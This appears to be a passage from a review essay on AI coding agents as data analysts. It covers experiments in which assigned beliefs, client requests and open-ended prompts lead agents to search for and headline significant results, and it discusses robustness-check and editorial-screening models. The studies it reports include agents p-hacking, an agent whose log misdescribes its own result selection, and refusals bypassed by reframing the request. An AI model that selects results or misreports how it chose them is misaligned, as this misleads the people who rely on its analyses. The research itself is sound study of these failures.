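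The gap of 34 to 66 points can't be attributed solely to wanting a particular answer, because the confirmation-seeking instructions also explain in detail how to get that answer and omit wording that the other three versions share. Bertran and colleagues suggest that a user who asks an AI assistant for supporting evidence does something similar. That may be true of a persistent user, but a single request contains much less guidance than these instructions did.

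In a shorter request, Alizadeh and colleagues told the agents to explore defensible alternatives and "select the results that most closely align" with the hypothesis that immigration reduces support. The number of Claude Code runs that reported that the hypothesis was supported rose from two of 20 to 18 of 20. Yet the share of Claude Code's estimates that were significantly negative rose only from 19% to 26%, and the confidence intervals overlapped. Codex changed little, going from three supportive verdicts to five. Its share of significantly positive estimates fell from 16% to 5%, in line with the request, but with 20 runs this could be chance.

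Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that the instruction biased Claude Code's interpretation but not its estimation. This seems right for the full set of estimates, but the agent may still have selected which ones to report. It was instructed to select, and a typical run already contained about ten significant negative estimates. An agent can build a supportive report from those without fitting any new models or changing the overall distribution of its estimates.

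Their explanation of how the verdicts changed is less convincing. They point out that fewer plans contained an explicit rule for deciding whether the data supported the hypothesis (eight of 20, down from 11), and that at least ten of the 12 runs without a rule reported support. But 18 runs reported support in total, so at least six of the eight runs with a rule did too, compared with none of the 11 under neutral instructions. Leaving out the rule therefore cannot be the main cause. Some of the rules were lenient. One run called support the fairest description because 16 of its 18 main effects were in the predicted direction, whether or not they were significant.

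### Stating a belief

Alizadeh and colleagues also ran a version that told the agents that they believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies and that they favoured tougher immigration laws, without requesting a particular result. The average estimate barely changed, from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations for both agents. Supportive verdicts rose from two to five of 20 for Claude Code and from three to four for Codex, increases that could be due to chance. Bertran's sceptical and positive versions also differed little, and together these results suggest that a user's opinion affects the analysis much less than a user's request.

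Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, found that an assigned belief alone could shift an AI analyst's conclusions. They chose four disputed questions: whether immigration affects support for welfare, whether coffee affects health, whether social media affects teenagers' mental health, and whether the ratio of two groups of gut bacteria affects body mass index. For each question they wrote two personas, short descriptions of scientists with opposing views. They gave each persona to 20 agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and told them all to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted ten models in each of ten rounds, then chose one of the 100 as its main finding. A run took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68.

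On all four questions, the agents' findings leaned towards their assigned beliefs. On the immigration question, the agents can be compared with people, because 42 of the human teams that analysed the same survey had stated a position on immigration. Estimates from the pro- and anti-immigration teams differed by 0.028 on average, or 2.8 percentage points in the predicted change in welfare support when immigrants' share of the population rises by one percentage point. The corresponding gap for the agents was 0.020, or 72% of the human gap.

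This comparison is limited because Miao and colleagues assigned the agents' beliefs, whereas the human researchers brought their own, along with any differences in training that went with them. The result also depends on the scale, since the agents disagreed somewhat less than people about the size of the effect but far more about how strong the evidence was. Miao and colleagues report that average scores (estimates divided by their standard errors) differed by 5.7 between the two groups of agents and by 0.6 between the human groups. Gunsilius and colleagues read the agents' gap as 4.2 from a figure in Miao and colleagues' paper, which would still be seven times the human gap.

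Miao and colleagues also shuffled the immigration figures among countries and survey years, which removed any systematic link with welfare attitudes. The personas still produced a gap of 0.008. There was no effect for either group to find, so different reasonable readings of the question are a much weaker explanation for this gap than for one on real data.

The agents' logs show that opposing personas had nearly identical average results after the first ten models. The averages then moved apart as each agent used earlier results to decide what to try next, and the choice of a final model widened the gap. In one case, two agents got similar negative estimates from a simple regression. The anti-immigration agent recorded them as consistent evidence that immigration lowers support. The pro-immigration agent wrote that differences between countries probably distorted them, and added controls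 for country and year.

Either response would look sensible in a report. Pro-immigration agents were also about twice as likely to measure immigration by yearly flows, which tended to give positive results, and less likely to use the total number of immigrants, which tended to give negative ones.

### What reviewers made of the reports

Miao and colleagues had an agent running a different model, GPT-5.4, review all 160 chosen analyses. The agent received a structured summary of each specification and judged whether any error was serious enough that the estimate should not be trusted. It passed 137 analyses (86%), and the pass rate did not differ significantly between opposing personas. The persona results above include only the analyses that passed.

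People with PhD-level training in statistics then reviewed 40 of the analyses without knowing that an AI had produced them. Each analysis had three reviewers, and 31 of the 40 (78%) received a pass from at least two. By this standard, most of the analyses were defensible, including some with opposite conclusions.

It is less clear how reliably a pass indicates a sound analysis. The human reviewers often disagreed with one another, with an agreement coefficient of 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The AI reviewer agreed with the human majority on 28 of the 40 analyses, or 70%, but when most analyses pass, two unrelated sets of verdicts would agree on roughly 60 to 70% of cases anyway. The reviewers also worked from summaries, after another agent had already repaired errors in the statistical inference.

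Bertran and colleagues' auditor had access to far more, including all the code and output, but it did not reliably catch some simple mistakes. In just under 1% of runs, the agent reported support for the hypothesis when its estimate pointed the wrong way, or the reverse. Bertran and colleagues corrected these errors with a fixed rule instead.

### Newer models and the same personas

Gunsilius and colleagues reran the immigration experiment with the original persona instructions. They first had to rebuild the data, because the file that Miao and colleagues had shared assigned some respondents to the wrong country and mixed up some survey questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the original model, produced much the same result on both files, so these errors do not explain the persona effect. On the corrected file, 13 of 18 anti-immigration agents reported a significant negative effect (originally 12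 of 17), and 9 of 19 pro-immigration agents reported a significant positive one (originally 9 of 17).

The effect did not appear in two newer models of a similar tier, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna. No agent reported a significant result in the direction of its persona. The average scores of the two groups differed by 0.4 for Sonnet 5.5 and 0.2 for GPT-6-Luna, in both cases slightly in the opposite direction to the assigned beliefs. The experiment used about 40 agents per model and could have missed a small effect, but the confidence intervals rule out persona-aligned results in more than about 10% of runs.

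Newer models can still be steered. Gunsilius and colleagues also gave GPT-6-Luna a request from an imaginary pro-immigration think tank that wanted to lead with its most compelling finding. In 13 of 20 runs, the model led with the same analysis, which showed that immigration lowers support for helping the unemployed. When the client was anti-immigration, it led with that analysis in 11 of 20 runs. The client's politics made little difference, but the model still searched for a striking result, and it nearly always found one in data with no real effects.

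### Why the experiments differ

These experiments left different things to the agent and measured different things afterwards.

| Experiment | Quantity to estimate | Analyses per run | Main outcome compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bertran and colleagues | Fixed | Up to the agent | Final verdict and estimate |
| Miao and colleagues | Open | 100, then choose one | The chosen estimate |
| Alizadeh and colleagues | Open | Up to the agent (53 or 18 on average) | All estimates, and the verdict |
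| Huang and colleagues | Partly open | One program per run | Final estimates |

The amount of search probably helps explain why beliefs mattered in Miao's experiment but hardly at all in the other two. Miao and colleagues required every agent to fit 100 models and pick one. The gap between personas was close to zero after the first ten, so if the agents had stopped there, the personas would have seemed to have little effect. Miao and colleagues also emphasized the belief more in their instructions. They told each agent to approach the analysis from its perspective and to trust its own judgement about which findings were credible, and they reminded it of that perspective in every round. Alizadeh and colleagues stated the belief once, at the start.

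The model matters too, since Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna ignored instructions that Sonnet 4.6 had followed. But stated beliefs only modestly moved the conclusions of the still older Sonnet 4.5 in a study by Bertran and colleagues, so a model's age doesn't fully explain the difference. A large shift seems to have required both a long search and a susceptible model. No one has varied the two separately, so this remains a guess.

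The finance study also differs in that GPT-5.2 had no access to the data, which were confidential. It wrote its code from a description of them and revised it only if the program failed or left outputs missing, so it could not look at an estimate and try something else. The narrow spread therefore reflects the model's default choices when it cannot react to results, and agents with access to the data might vary more.

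Fixing the question in advance reduces disagreement, but fixing only part of it may not do much. When Miao and colleagues specified both the outcome and the measure of immigration, a similar gap between personas remained. More detail helps. Bertran and colleagues gave agents the full documented specification from one human team's analysis of the football data and let them depart from it where they saw good reason. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's original result.

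Alizadeh and colleagues asked agents to reproduce 72 published coefficients on immigration and social policy. Claude Code matched the sign and significance of 69% of the coefficients using only the description of the methods, and Codex matched 78%. Given the original code, both reproduced essentially all of them exactly. Some of the failures without the code came from choices missing from the published paper, such as how to treat an income of 999,996, which was a code for "no answer".

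None of these experiments studied people using agents for their own research, where several rounds of feedback from the user could shift the result more than any single instruction tested here. Much of the evidence also comes from the immigration question. Three of the groups used it, and two of those used no other question to test the effect of beliefs.

The results may not last long either. Queen and Zou (2026), cited by Gunsilius and colleagues, found that most results about language models disappear or weaken within 15 months of publication. James Zou also co-wrote the persona study, whose main result did not appear on newer models within the year.

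*The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) suggests asking which part of a conclusion depends on the particular system tested. Measurements of what a model can or will do tend to go out of date quickly, while findings about people and institutions may last longer. On that view, the 66-point gap and the 72% figure describe models that their developers have already replaced. The finding that one dataset can support opposite conclusions, each acceptable to a reviewer, depends less on the model, since human teams had shown this before anyone tested AI agents.

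## AI agents that search for a significant result

The newer models ignored the political personas that researchers assigned them, but they still searched for the strongest result. This can happen without any aim to mislead, simply because of how a coding agent works through a dataset.

### How a coding agent analyses data

A coding agent is a language model connected to a computer. The model only produces text, but when it writes a command in a set format, a separate program runs the command and adds the output to the text that the model reads next. The model then decides what to do based on everything it has read so far, and this continues until it gives a final answer. In a data analysis, the agent typically does the following:

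1. It inspects the data, reading the codebook and printing summaries such as averages and counts of missing values.
2. It writes code for an analysis and runs it.
3. It reads the estimate and the p-value.
4. It revises the analysis, perhaps with a different outcome, group or set of controls, and runs it again.
5. It chooses one analysis as its main finding, saves the code and writes a report.

Selection can begin at the first step, as it did for the agent that compared teenagers with adults before choosing which group to test. Every later result also stays in the text the model reads, so it can influence what the agent tries next, when it stops and what it reports.

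Gunsilius and colleagues recorded these steps in 2,944 runs of GPT-6-Luna. Each agent received data on a random 150 of the 410 fast-food restaurants that David Card and Alan Krueger had surveyed before and after New Jersey raised its minimum wage in 1992. Data inspection made up 85% of the steps in the first tenth of a run. About 98% of the agents ran an analysis before they wrote any script, and 23.5% changed the script containing their final analysis after starting the report. The researchers had told the agents to explore several defensible analyses and lead with the most statistically compelling one, so these figures don't show how much an agent would explore unprompted.

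The agents' choices depended on the results. Gunsilius and colleagues re-estimated each agent's final model with the other common measures of employment, and with or without adjusting for restaurant chain. The agents chose each option at least twice as often, and in one case 12.6 times as often, when it gave the lowest p-value. But in 39% of the cases where another measure would have given a lower p-value, they still used full-time-equivalent employment without managers, apparently as a default. A stronger model reviewed the analyses and found 98.5% methodologically sound, so a reviewer who saw only one would usually have had little to object to.

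An agent's own account doesn't reliably show whether it selected its result. When GPT-6-Luna worked for the imaginary pro-immigration think tank, it ran the same regression on six questions about welfare. After running the first, it wrote in its log that the others were a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision". It then led with the question about the unemployed because that one had "the clearest negative estimate".

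Even a mild preference for small p-values distorts the results. Gunsilius and colleagues give the example of an agent with two analyses to choose from, which reports the first with probability 1 − *p*, where *p* is that analysis's p-value. It would report a p-value of 0.01 99% of the time and a p-value of 0.60 40% of the time. If there is no effect, every p-value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, so the agent reports the first analysis half the time overall. The share of those reports with a p-value below 0.05 is

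∫₀^0.05 (1 − *t*) d*t* ÷ ½ = 2(0.05) − 0.05² = 0.0975,

or nearly double the usual rate.

Some agents search more openly. In *The era of the statisticAIn?*, Kucharski describes giving Claude Code a behavioural dataset on 100 people and asking whether it contained any interesting patterns. Within minutes, the agent had tested all pairwise correlations and reported the strongest, that more educated people had fewer leisure activities a month (p = 0.019). It disclosed the search, but even a dataset with only ten variables has 45 pairs, and if none were related, on average about one would still have a p-value that low.

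### Trials with no real effects

Gunsilius and colleagues also measured how often agents report a significant result when there is no real effect. They simulated 100 datasets from an imaginary randomised trial of an employment-support programme that had no effect on any outcome. The trial had 2,000 participants at four sites and nine outcomes, including employment, earnings, debt and psychological distress, each measured after 6 and 12 months.

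Each agent received one dataset and a request for a compelling, defensible finding to motivate the team's next study. The request encouraged it to compare outcomes and groups of participants, but also asked it to explain its choice and discuss the exploratory nature of the finding. The codebook specified the type of regression and standard errors. The four agents led with a significant result far more often than the 5% of the time expected from a single planned test:

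- GPT-6-Luna in 97 of 99 usable reports (98%)
- GPT-6.1-Sol in 88 of 100
- Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 74 of 100
- Claude Opus 5.5 in 52 of 97 (54%)

Nine outcomes at two dates give 18 comparisons. If these were independent, at least one would be significant in about 60% of datasets. The true figure is lower because outcomes such as employment and earnings are correlated. An agent that reached 88% or 98% must also have chosen among subgroups or sets of controls.

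AI agents might behave unusually on simulated data, so Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the exercise with data from three published studies. In the studies of a workplace wellness programme and an information video for working mothers, they shuffled the labels showing which participants had received the treatment. For a consumer survey, they invented a treatment. GPT-6-Luna reported a significant effect in 99 of 102 datasets.

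They then gave the employment programme a real effect, so that it raised employment after 12 months by 6.2 percentage points, with knock-on effects on hours, earnings and training. A planned test of employment detected the effect in 79% of datasets. GPT-6-Luna reported a significant result in all 99, but in 12 of them it chose an outcome that the programme had not changed. With an effect of 9.6 points, it chose such an outcome only once. Such a search can therefore find a real effect that is large enough to stand out, but the agent's p-value looks much the same whether or not there is one.

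These trials tested open-ended requests, which leave an agent far more room to select than a detailed specification would. The agents arguably did what they were asked, which was to look around and report a finding. But they could have answered that nothing in the data stood out, and Opus 5.5 led with a non-significant result in nearly half of its reports.

### Why the agents' own corrections did not help

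Agents often recognised that they had run many tests, and many of their reports included a Bonferroni correction or a similar adjustment, such as Holm's method. Holm's method applies the Bonferroni threshold to the smallest p-value and slightly looser thresholds to the rest. The table covers only the reports that led with a significant result, all of which were false positives. "The opening" means the first 800 characters of a report.

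| Agent | Tests the agent said it ran (median) | Applied a correction | Gave the corrected p-value in the opening | Gave no concrete reason for doubt in the opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 90 | 58% | 7% | 85% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 312 | 100% | 25% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 342 | 100% | 7% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 378 | 96% | 10% | 35% |

The agents never returned the corrected value as the p-value for their main finding. A reader of the whole report would often have learned that the finding was weak. The two Claude models did better, stating in the opening of more than half of their significant reports that the finding failed, for example because it was no longer significant after a correction. But anyone who used only the headline p-value would have missed this.

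Moving the corrected value to the top would help readers, but it would not make the correction valid. A valid correction would have to cover every analysis the agent might have reported on other data, but an agent counts only the tests it ran. On the full restaurant data, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 specifications and used Holm's method to raise its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. When Gunsilius and colleagues reran the agent on random subsets of the restaurants, it counted from 6 to 194 specifications. For the original p-value of 0.027, a count of 6 would have given a corrected value of about 0.16, and any count above 37 would have given 1.

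Between 25% and 36% of the reruns chose an analysis that was not among the original 26. In total, the reruns reported 129 different analyses. Gunsilius and colleagues conclude that the agent's list was too short to be valid, even though it was long enough to erase the finding.

Even with a complete list, Bonferroni's guarantee applies to an agent's reports as a whole, not to its reports of any particular analysis. Suppose an agent runs two tests, A and B, and there is no real effect in either. It reports B if B's p-value is below 0.025 and otherwise reports A. With a Bonferroni correction, at most 5% of its reports are false positives. But every report of B is a false positive, because the agent reports B only when the result is significant.

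Inconsistent corrections for multiple testing also discard real effects more or less at random. GPT-6.1-Sol reported the same analysis for all 49 simulated datasets with a moderate true effect on employment, but it corrected for 18 tests in 40 runs and made no correction in the other nine. Only 30 of the 49 effects remained significant. At least nine findings with p-values between 0.003 and 0.02 lost significance after correction, while three in the same range stayed significant because the agent had not corrected them. When the correction was instead based on the p-values that GPT-6.1-Sol reported for this analysis when there was no effect, 39 of the 49 remained significant.

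### Requests that agents refuse

In *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?*, Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026) found that the two agents sometimes refused to p-hack, depending on how the request was worded. They ran 640 sessions using data from four political science papers and eight prompts, an average of ten sessions for each combination of agent, paper and prompt. Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues (2026), in *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale*, cite the study as evidence that someone can get past a refusal by reframing the request.

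Claude Sonnet 5.5 was similarly inconsistent in the experiments by Gunsilius and colleagues. With the restaurant data, it declined to lead with the most statistically compelling result in 97% of runs. In one run it wrote that picking the smallest p-value from about 30 looks "would overstate the evidence". It chose the same analysis about 90% of the time, whether or not the result was favourable. It named Card and Krueger's study in 19% of runs, so recognising the data might have made it more careful. But it behaved much the same after Gunsilius and colleagues disguised the source. In the employment trials, however, it led with a false positive 74 times out of 100. The two tasks differed in both data and wording, so it isn't clear which explains the change in behaviour.

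Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, found some evidence that more capable models are not harder to sway. They simulated medical procedure prices before and after hospital mergers, with a known effect that was delayed and differed between groups. They then asked 14 models to analyse the data, with and without cues about the result the user wanted. The models that were most accurate under neutral wording were often the ones whose conclusions shifted most with the cues.

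Allen and Peterson suggest that a model that knows more ways to analyse the data has more to choose from, and that a model that reads context well may also pick up on what the user hopes to hear. Their experiment is stronger evidence for the pattern than for this explanation, and the pattern may not be general. In the zero-effect trials, each company's stronger model reported fewer false positives than its weaker one (88% against 98% for OpenAI, and 54% against 74% for Anthropic). However, those trials compared only two pairs of models, and the request did not favour a particular conclusion.

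### Searches outside the laboratory

There is less evidence about what happens in everyday use. Daley and colleagues built an agent at Meta that helps staff with A/B tests, which randomly assign users to different versions of a product and compare the outcomes. The agent's model chooses which procedures to run, but fixed code calculates every number. This protects against invented or miscalculated results, but the agent can still choose which correct number to show.

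In a number of sessions, the agent recommended p-hacking techniques, such as removing readings from unfavourable days. Some users had pushed for this by asking it to look for a week in which the result was significant, or for a justification to drop a particular date. Daley and colleagues show that this happens at a large company, but they do not say how many sessions were affected.

They say the risk is greater mainly because checking another metric or time window now takes seconds. Even a few checks can produce a false positive. If an experiment with no effect runs for four weeks and the weeks are independent, there is about a 19% chance that at least one week will show a significant result. The chance is higher for someone who checks all 22 possible seven-day windows.

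Meta now audits completed sessions for searches across metrics or time windows, exclusions added after someone has seen the results, and experiments that staff extended after checking interim results. Staff may still look anywhere when they are trying to find a fault, but they should base product launch decisions on the metrics, success criteria and duration they chose before the experiment began.

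Published research gives a more ambiguous picture. In *Explosion of formulaic research articles*, Spick (2025) searched for papers that used the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), a large public dataset on Americans' health, to link a single predictor to a single health condition. He found 341 from the past decade, with about four a year from 2014 to 2021 and 190 between January and 9 October 2024.

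Spick found that the papers did not account for the risk of false discoveries. Some researchers also used only certain years or groups of participants without a clear reason, which suggests that they may have chosen them after seeing the results. Selection could produce misleading findings even if every team ran only one test, because NHANES contains a great many possible pairs of predictor and condition. If many teams each test a different pair and mostly publish significant results, the literature resembles the output of one agent that searched through all the pairs.

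The rise in papers does not prove that AI caused it. Spick names AI as a risk, along with paper mills, businesses that produce papers for sale, but he did not establish who used AI or for what. The timing is also evidence against coding agents as the main cause, because his figures imply that roughly 120 of the papers appeared in 2022 and 2023, and coding agents did not come into wide use until early 2025. Earlier AI tools may have helped people write the papers faster, and so may ready-made code for downloading and analysing the survey data.

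### Wrong tests and selected tests

An agent can also produce a false finding by using the wrong test. This problem differs from selection, though a reader may not be able to tell which one occurred. A wrong test can give too many false positives even if someone planned it in advance, whereas a test selected for its result may be sound and would then give false positives at the usual rate on new data.

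GPT-6-Luna's tests were individually valid. Gunsilius and colleagues took the programs it had written for the trials with a real effect and ran them on new datasets with no effect. The programs gave significant results between 4.1% and 5.9% of the time, close to the intended 5%. The false positives in the zero-effect trials therefore came from choosing among the tests.

In *Fisher-R1*, Miao, Mu and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents that choose the wrong statistical test. They built P-Bench, a set of 425 tasks based on economics papers, biology papers and biostatistics teaching materials. Each task gives an agent a dataset and a question but no statistical method. The agent has to choose a method, calculate a p-value and decide whether to reject the null hypothesis. Miao, Mu and colleagues then compare its answer with the result of a reference analysis that they ran and had experts check.

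In one task, GPT-5.4 had to test whether tumours with more mutations also differ in purity, the share of a sample made up of cancer cells. A few extreme data points made the relationship look highly significant in a linear regression. GPT-5.4 noticed these outliers but used linear regression anyway. A test based on ranks, which limits the influence of extreme values, correctly found no significant relationship. The agent did not have to search for this false positive, which came from the first unsuitable test it ran.

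Miao, Mu and colleagues also trained an agent, Fisher-R1, to choose better tests. It first learned to imitate 3,851 worked analyses by Claude Sonnet 4.6. It then practised on simulated tasks with known answers and received a reward that depended mostly on how close its p-value was to the correct one. To calculate closeness, they converted each p-value to the equivalent score on a normal distribution, *z*, capped at 5. This part of the reward is

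exp(−|*z*(reported) − *z*(correct)|).

Suppose the correct p-value is 0.20 and the agent reports 0.04. The two scores are 1.28 and 2.05, so the agent gets about 46% of the maximum reward. It would get the same reward for reporting 0.20 when the correct value is 0.04. An agent trained this way gains nothing by making a result look more significant than it is.

The training worked. On P-Bench, Fisher-R1 outperformed GPT-5.4, and its success rate was on average 21% higher in relative terms than that of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a larger Chinese model. A relative gain of that size would raise a success rate of 50% to about 60%. However, P-Bench accepts only one p-value per task, within some margin, although competent analysts can defend different ones. This matters less for tasks built around textbook mistakes, such as ignoring outliers or treating clustered observations as independent.

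It is much less clear that this training would reduce selection. Each task has one question with one correct answer, so the agent never has to decide which of many findings to emphasize. An agent could get every P-Bench task right and still run 18 sound tests on the employment trial and report the best result.

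## What a list of robustness checks proves when checks are cheap

Empirical papers usually include robustness checks, which repeat the main analysis with one or more choices changed. An economist who finds that a minimum wage reduced employment might drop the largest city, measure employment differently or add controls, then print the results side by side in a table. If the effect appears in every column, readers infer that it doesn't depend on one arbitrary choice. But the economist decides which columns to print, and someone with an AI agent can run hundreds of checks and leave out the ones that failed.

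### Why checks used to be persuasive

A table of robustness checks used to be convincing partly because it took much more work to produce one for a false claim. Suppose a check passes with probability 0.6 if the claim is true and 0.05 if it is false, and that a convincing table needs five passes. On average, an author has to run about eight checks to get five passes for a true claim (5/0.6) and 100 for a false one (5/0.05). If each check takes a day, eight days is a normal part of writing a paper, but few people would spend 100 days supporting a false claim. If checks become 100 times faster, the table for the false claim takes one day, which is too little to deter anyone, even though it is still 12 times as much work as the table for the true claim.

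Economists call this costly signalling, which *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) traces to Spence (1973). An action can separate people with different private characteristics if it is worth doing for some of them but not for others. In Achim's model of peer review, the editor can observe a project's scope but cannot directly observe its quality, and weaker researchers find broad projects hard to imitate. As research becomes easier to produce, the editor has to demand broader projects to stop weaker researchers from copying stronger ones, and reviewers must check the extra material. Separating the two groups equally well eventually takes more reviewer time than any finite budget allows.

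Achim's model covers research output in general, but the same reasoning applies to robustness checks. There is some evidence of a similar loss of information in academic writing. Achim cites a 2025 study by Kusumegi and colleagues, which found that more sophisticated writing was associated with greater publication success in manuscripts written without AI, but with less success in those written with it.

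Authors' tables of robustness checks were an imperfect guide even when checks took more work to run. Campbell, Brodeur and colleagues ran their own robustness tests on 17 non-experimental papers from the *American Economic Review*, eight from 2013 and nine from 2022 and 2023. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The robustness reproducibility of the American Economic Review* (2025), they included tests that expert reviewers considered at least as valid as the original analyses. On average, 51% of a paper's tests were significant, and the share ranged from 0% to 93%. The test statistics averaged 70% of their original size. At that ratio, a statistic of 2.5 would fall to 1.75, below the usual significance threshold of 1.96.

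These results suggest that checks chosen by someone else can give a quite different impression from the author's own. They do not show that the authors hid failed checks, because journals favour significant main results, and an estimate selected for significance will tend to look weaker in any later test. Economists whom the team surveyed overestimated how robust the papers were, although they could predict which were the most robust.

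### What a reanalysis costs now

Checking published work used to take a lot of labour. Abel Brodeur and more than 200 co-authors reproduced the analyses in 110 articles and ran robustness checks on them for *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (2026). A post on Andrew Gelman's blog, *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science* (2026), suggests that a project that once took years may now take one graduate student a summer.

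Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the text and data of published social science papers, without the original code, and asked them to reproduce the results. Average run times ranged from 8 to 35 minutes per paper, depending on the agent, and average costs ranged from $0.93 to $7.54 for the agents that reported them. The slowest and most expensive agent was also the most accurate, with over 80% of its reproduced coefficients falling within the original 95% confidence intervals.

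A fuller assessment costs more, but still far less than a researcher's time. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), agents tested how the headline results of ten management studies changed under alternative analyses. The median cost was $56 per paper (range $28 to $96), and the median agent time was 3.2 hours.

*Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) warns that authors can use the same agents to search for favourable results. They may not need to ask for different specifications, because running an agent again could give them new numbers to choose from. When Kohler and colleagues ran two agents on the same 20 papers three times each, the tables were mostly of similar quality from run to run, but about half of the individual coefficients differed by a statistically significant amount.

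### Sekeres's model of selected checks

Sekeres, in *Optimal Editorial Screening Under Cheap Testing*, models how making checks easier to run affects their value as evidence. In the model, a journal editor has to decide whether to publish a claim. Before seeing any evidence, the editor thinks the claim is true with probability π. There is a fixed set of reasonable tests. Each passes with probability *a* if the claim is false and with a higher probability *b* if it is true, and the tests are independent given whether the claim is true. The author runs *n* tests and chooses which results to show. The editor publishes if the author can show at least *k* passes.

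An editor who forgets that the author chose the tests will treat each pass as if the test had been picked at random. Each pass then multiplies the editor's odds that the claim is true by *b*/*a*. With *a* = 0.05 and *b* = 0.6, that factor is 12, so five passes multiply the odds by 12⁵, or about 249,000.

That calculation is correct only if the author ran exactly five tests. Otherwise, the editor has learned only that the author could find *k* passes somewhere among *n* tests. If the claim is false, the probability of this is

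*F* = Σ C(*n*, *j*) *a*^*j* (1 − *a*)^(*n*−*j*), summed from *j* = *k* to *n*,

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* tests from *n*. The probability for a true claim, *T*, has the same form with *b* in place of *a*. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the claim is true, given that the author met the requirement, is

π*T* / (π*T* + (1 − π)*F*).

If *k* stays fixed while *n* grows, this probability falls back to π, as it did in Pollanen's model, where one significant result was enough. The chance that a false claim gets fewer than *k* passes is the sum of C(*n*, *j*) *a*^*j* (1 − *a*)^(*n*−*j*) from *j* = 0 to *k* − 1, which always has *k* terms. In each term, C(*n*, *j*) is at most *n*^*j*, which grows only as a power of *n*, while (1 − *a*)^(*n*−*j*) shrinks exponentially. Every term goes to zero, so *F* goes to 1. The same argument applies to *T*. As both approach 1,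 the formula approaches π/(π + 1 − π) = π, so the editor learns nothing from seeing the requirement met.

The table shows how quickly this happens with *a* = 0.05, *b* = 0.6 and π = 0.3. The last column gives the smallest requirement that would make the editor at least 95% sure.

| Tests run | Chance that a false claim gets at least 5 passes | Probability that the claim is true, given at least 5 passes | Passes needed for 95% certainty |
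|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.00003% | 99.999% | 3 |
| 20 | 0.3% | 99.4% | 4 |
| 50 | 10% | 81% | 7 |
| 100 | 56% | 43% | 11 |
| 200 | 97% | 31% | 18 |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 30% | about 65 |

A moderate amount of searching makes the five-pass rule work better. An author who ran only five tests would meet it 8% of the time with a true claim, because all five would have to pass. With 20 tests, nearly every true claim meets it and almost no false one does. The rule starts to fail when the expected number of lucky passes, *n* × *a*, gets close to the number required. An author with a false claim can expect five lucky passes from 100 tests.

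The number of passes the editor requires therefore has to grow roughly in proportion to the number of tests. If it falls below 5% of the tests, almost every false claim will eventually meet it. If it stays at a fixed share between 5% and 60%, almost every true claim will meet it and almost no false one will. Sekeres shows that a false claim's chance of meeting it then shrinks exponentially as tests are added. For example, if the editor requires 30% of the tests to pass, every ten additional tests divide that chance by about 25.

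To set such a requirement, an editor needs to know roughly how many tests the author could have run. That number is limited by how many reasonable tests exist. If there are only 20, an author who runs them all will find five passes for a false claim just 0.3% of the time, and cheaper computing can't raise that rate.

### From 50 checks to 7,000

In an earlier paper, Nic Fishman and Gabriel Sekeres used data from economics to estimate how far the requirement would have to rise. The blogger dyb gives the main figures in a summary with the same title as the paper, *Editorial Screening when Science is Cheap*. An automated system built on Claude Code took 14 minutes to reproduce a paper's baseline results. Fishman and Sekeres compared this with the fastest human reanalysis in a 41-paper replication project, which took 40 hours; the average was 13 days. By their comparison, the time needed for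 an analysis had fallen to about 1/172 of what it was.

In one study, researchers took 50 checks as the old norm because that was the median number of regressions authors reported. They also had AI agents run 5,793 specifications on published economics papers and used the results to model how test statistics vary within and between papers. From these estimates, they calculated that an editor would now have to require 6,994 passing checks, about 140 times the old norm, to keep the share of false claims among accepted papers at 5%.

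Fishman and Sekeres meant this to show that counting checks leads to absurdity. No author could sensibly present 7,000 checks and no referee could read them, so they concluded that journals should stop counting. They proposed that researchers commit to a full set of specifications before seeing any results, and that machines run and audit the whole set.

They also proved that, in their model, the more obvious remedy of a stricter significance threshold is always worse than requiring more passes. Authors respond to it by searching harder, while the editor still sees only a few selected results.

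The figure of 7,000 is fragile because it depends on a ratio from a single timing comparison. Fishman and Sekeres gave 1/103 as a more conservative estimate, and another AI system would produce a different ratio. The human reanalysis may also have involved more than reproducing the baseline.

Some checks took little work even without coding agents. Bruns and Ioannidis, like Klau and colleagues, fitted thousands of models well before such agents existed. Once an analyst has written the first regression, a short loop can add and remove controls. Agents save more time on checks that require new code, such as rebuilding a variable from the raw data or fitting a different type of model. The cost of a check may therefore have fallen by a factor of much more than 172 in some cases and hardly at all in others.

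The calibration also depends on how Fishman and Sekeres decided which papers were false. They couldn't observe this, so they fitted a model with three groups of papers, which differed in the typical size of their test statistics. The "null" group made up 62% of papers and was centred on a test statistic of about 1.6. With the model's assumed standard deviation of 1, around 36% of the statistics in that group would exceed 1.96, compared with 5% for a claim with no effect and unbiased tests. The group may include small real effects, biased specifications and results that the original authors had already selected. They counted the papers with the largest statistics as true, although a serious bias could also produce statistics that large.

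### What readers can infer from missing results

If readers know that authors leave out failed checks, they can treat a missing check as a bad sign. Grossman (1981) and Milgrom (1981) developed the classic form of this argument for sellers who know the quality of their goods and can prove it. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and buyers assume that a seller who says nothing has goods of average quality, 50. Every seller above 50 then gains by disclosing. Once they do, the average among silent sellers falls to 25, so those above 25 also disclose, and so on. In the end only the sellers with the worst goods stay silent, and buyers are right to infer low quality from silence.

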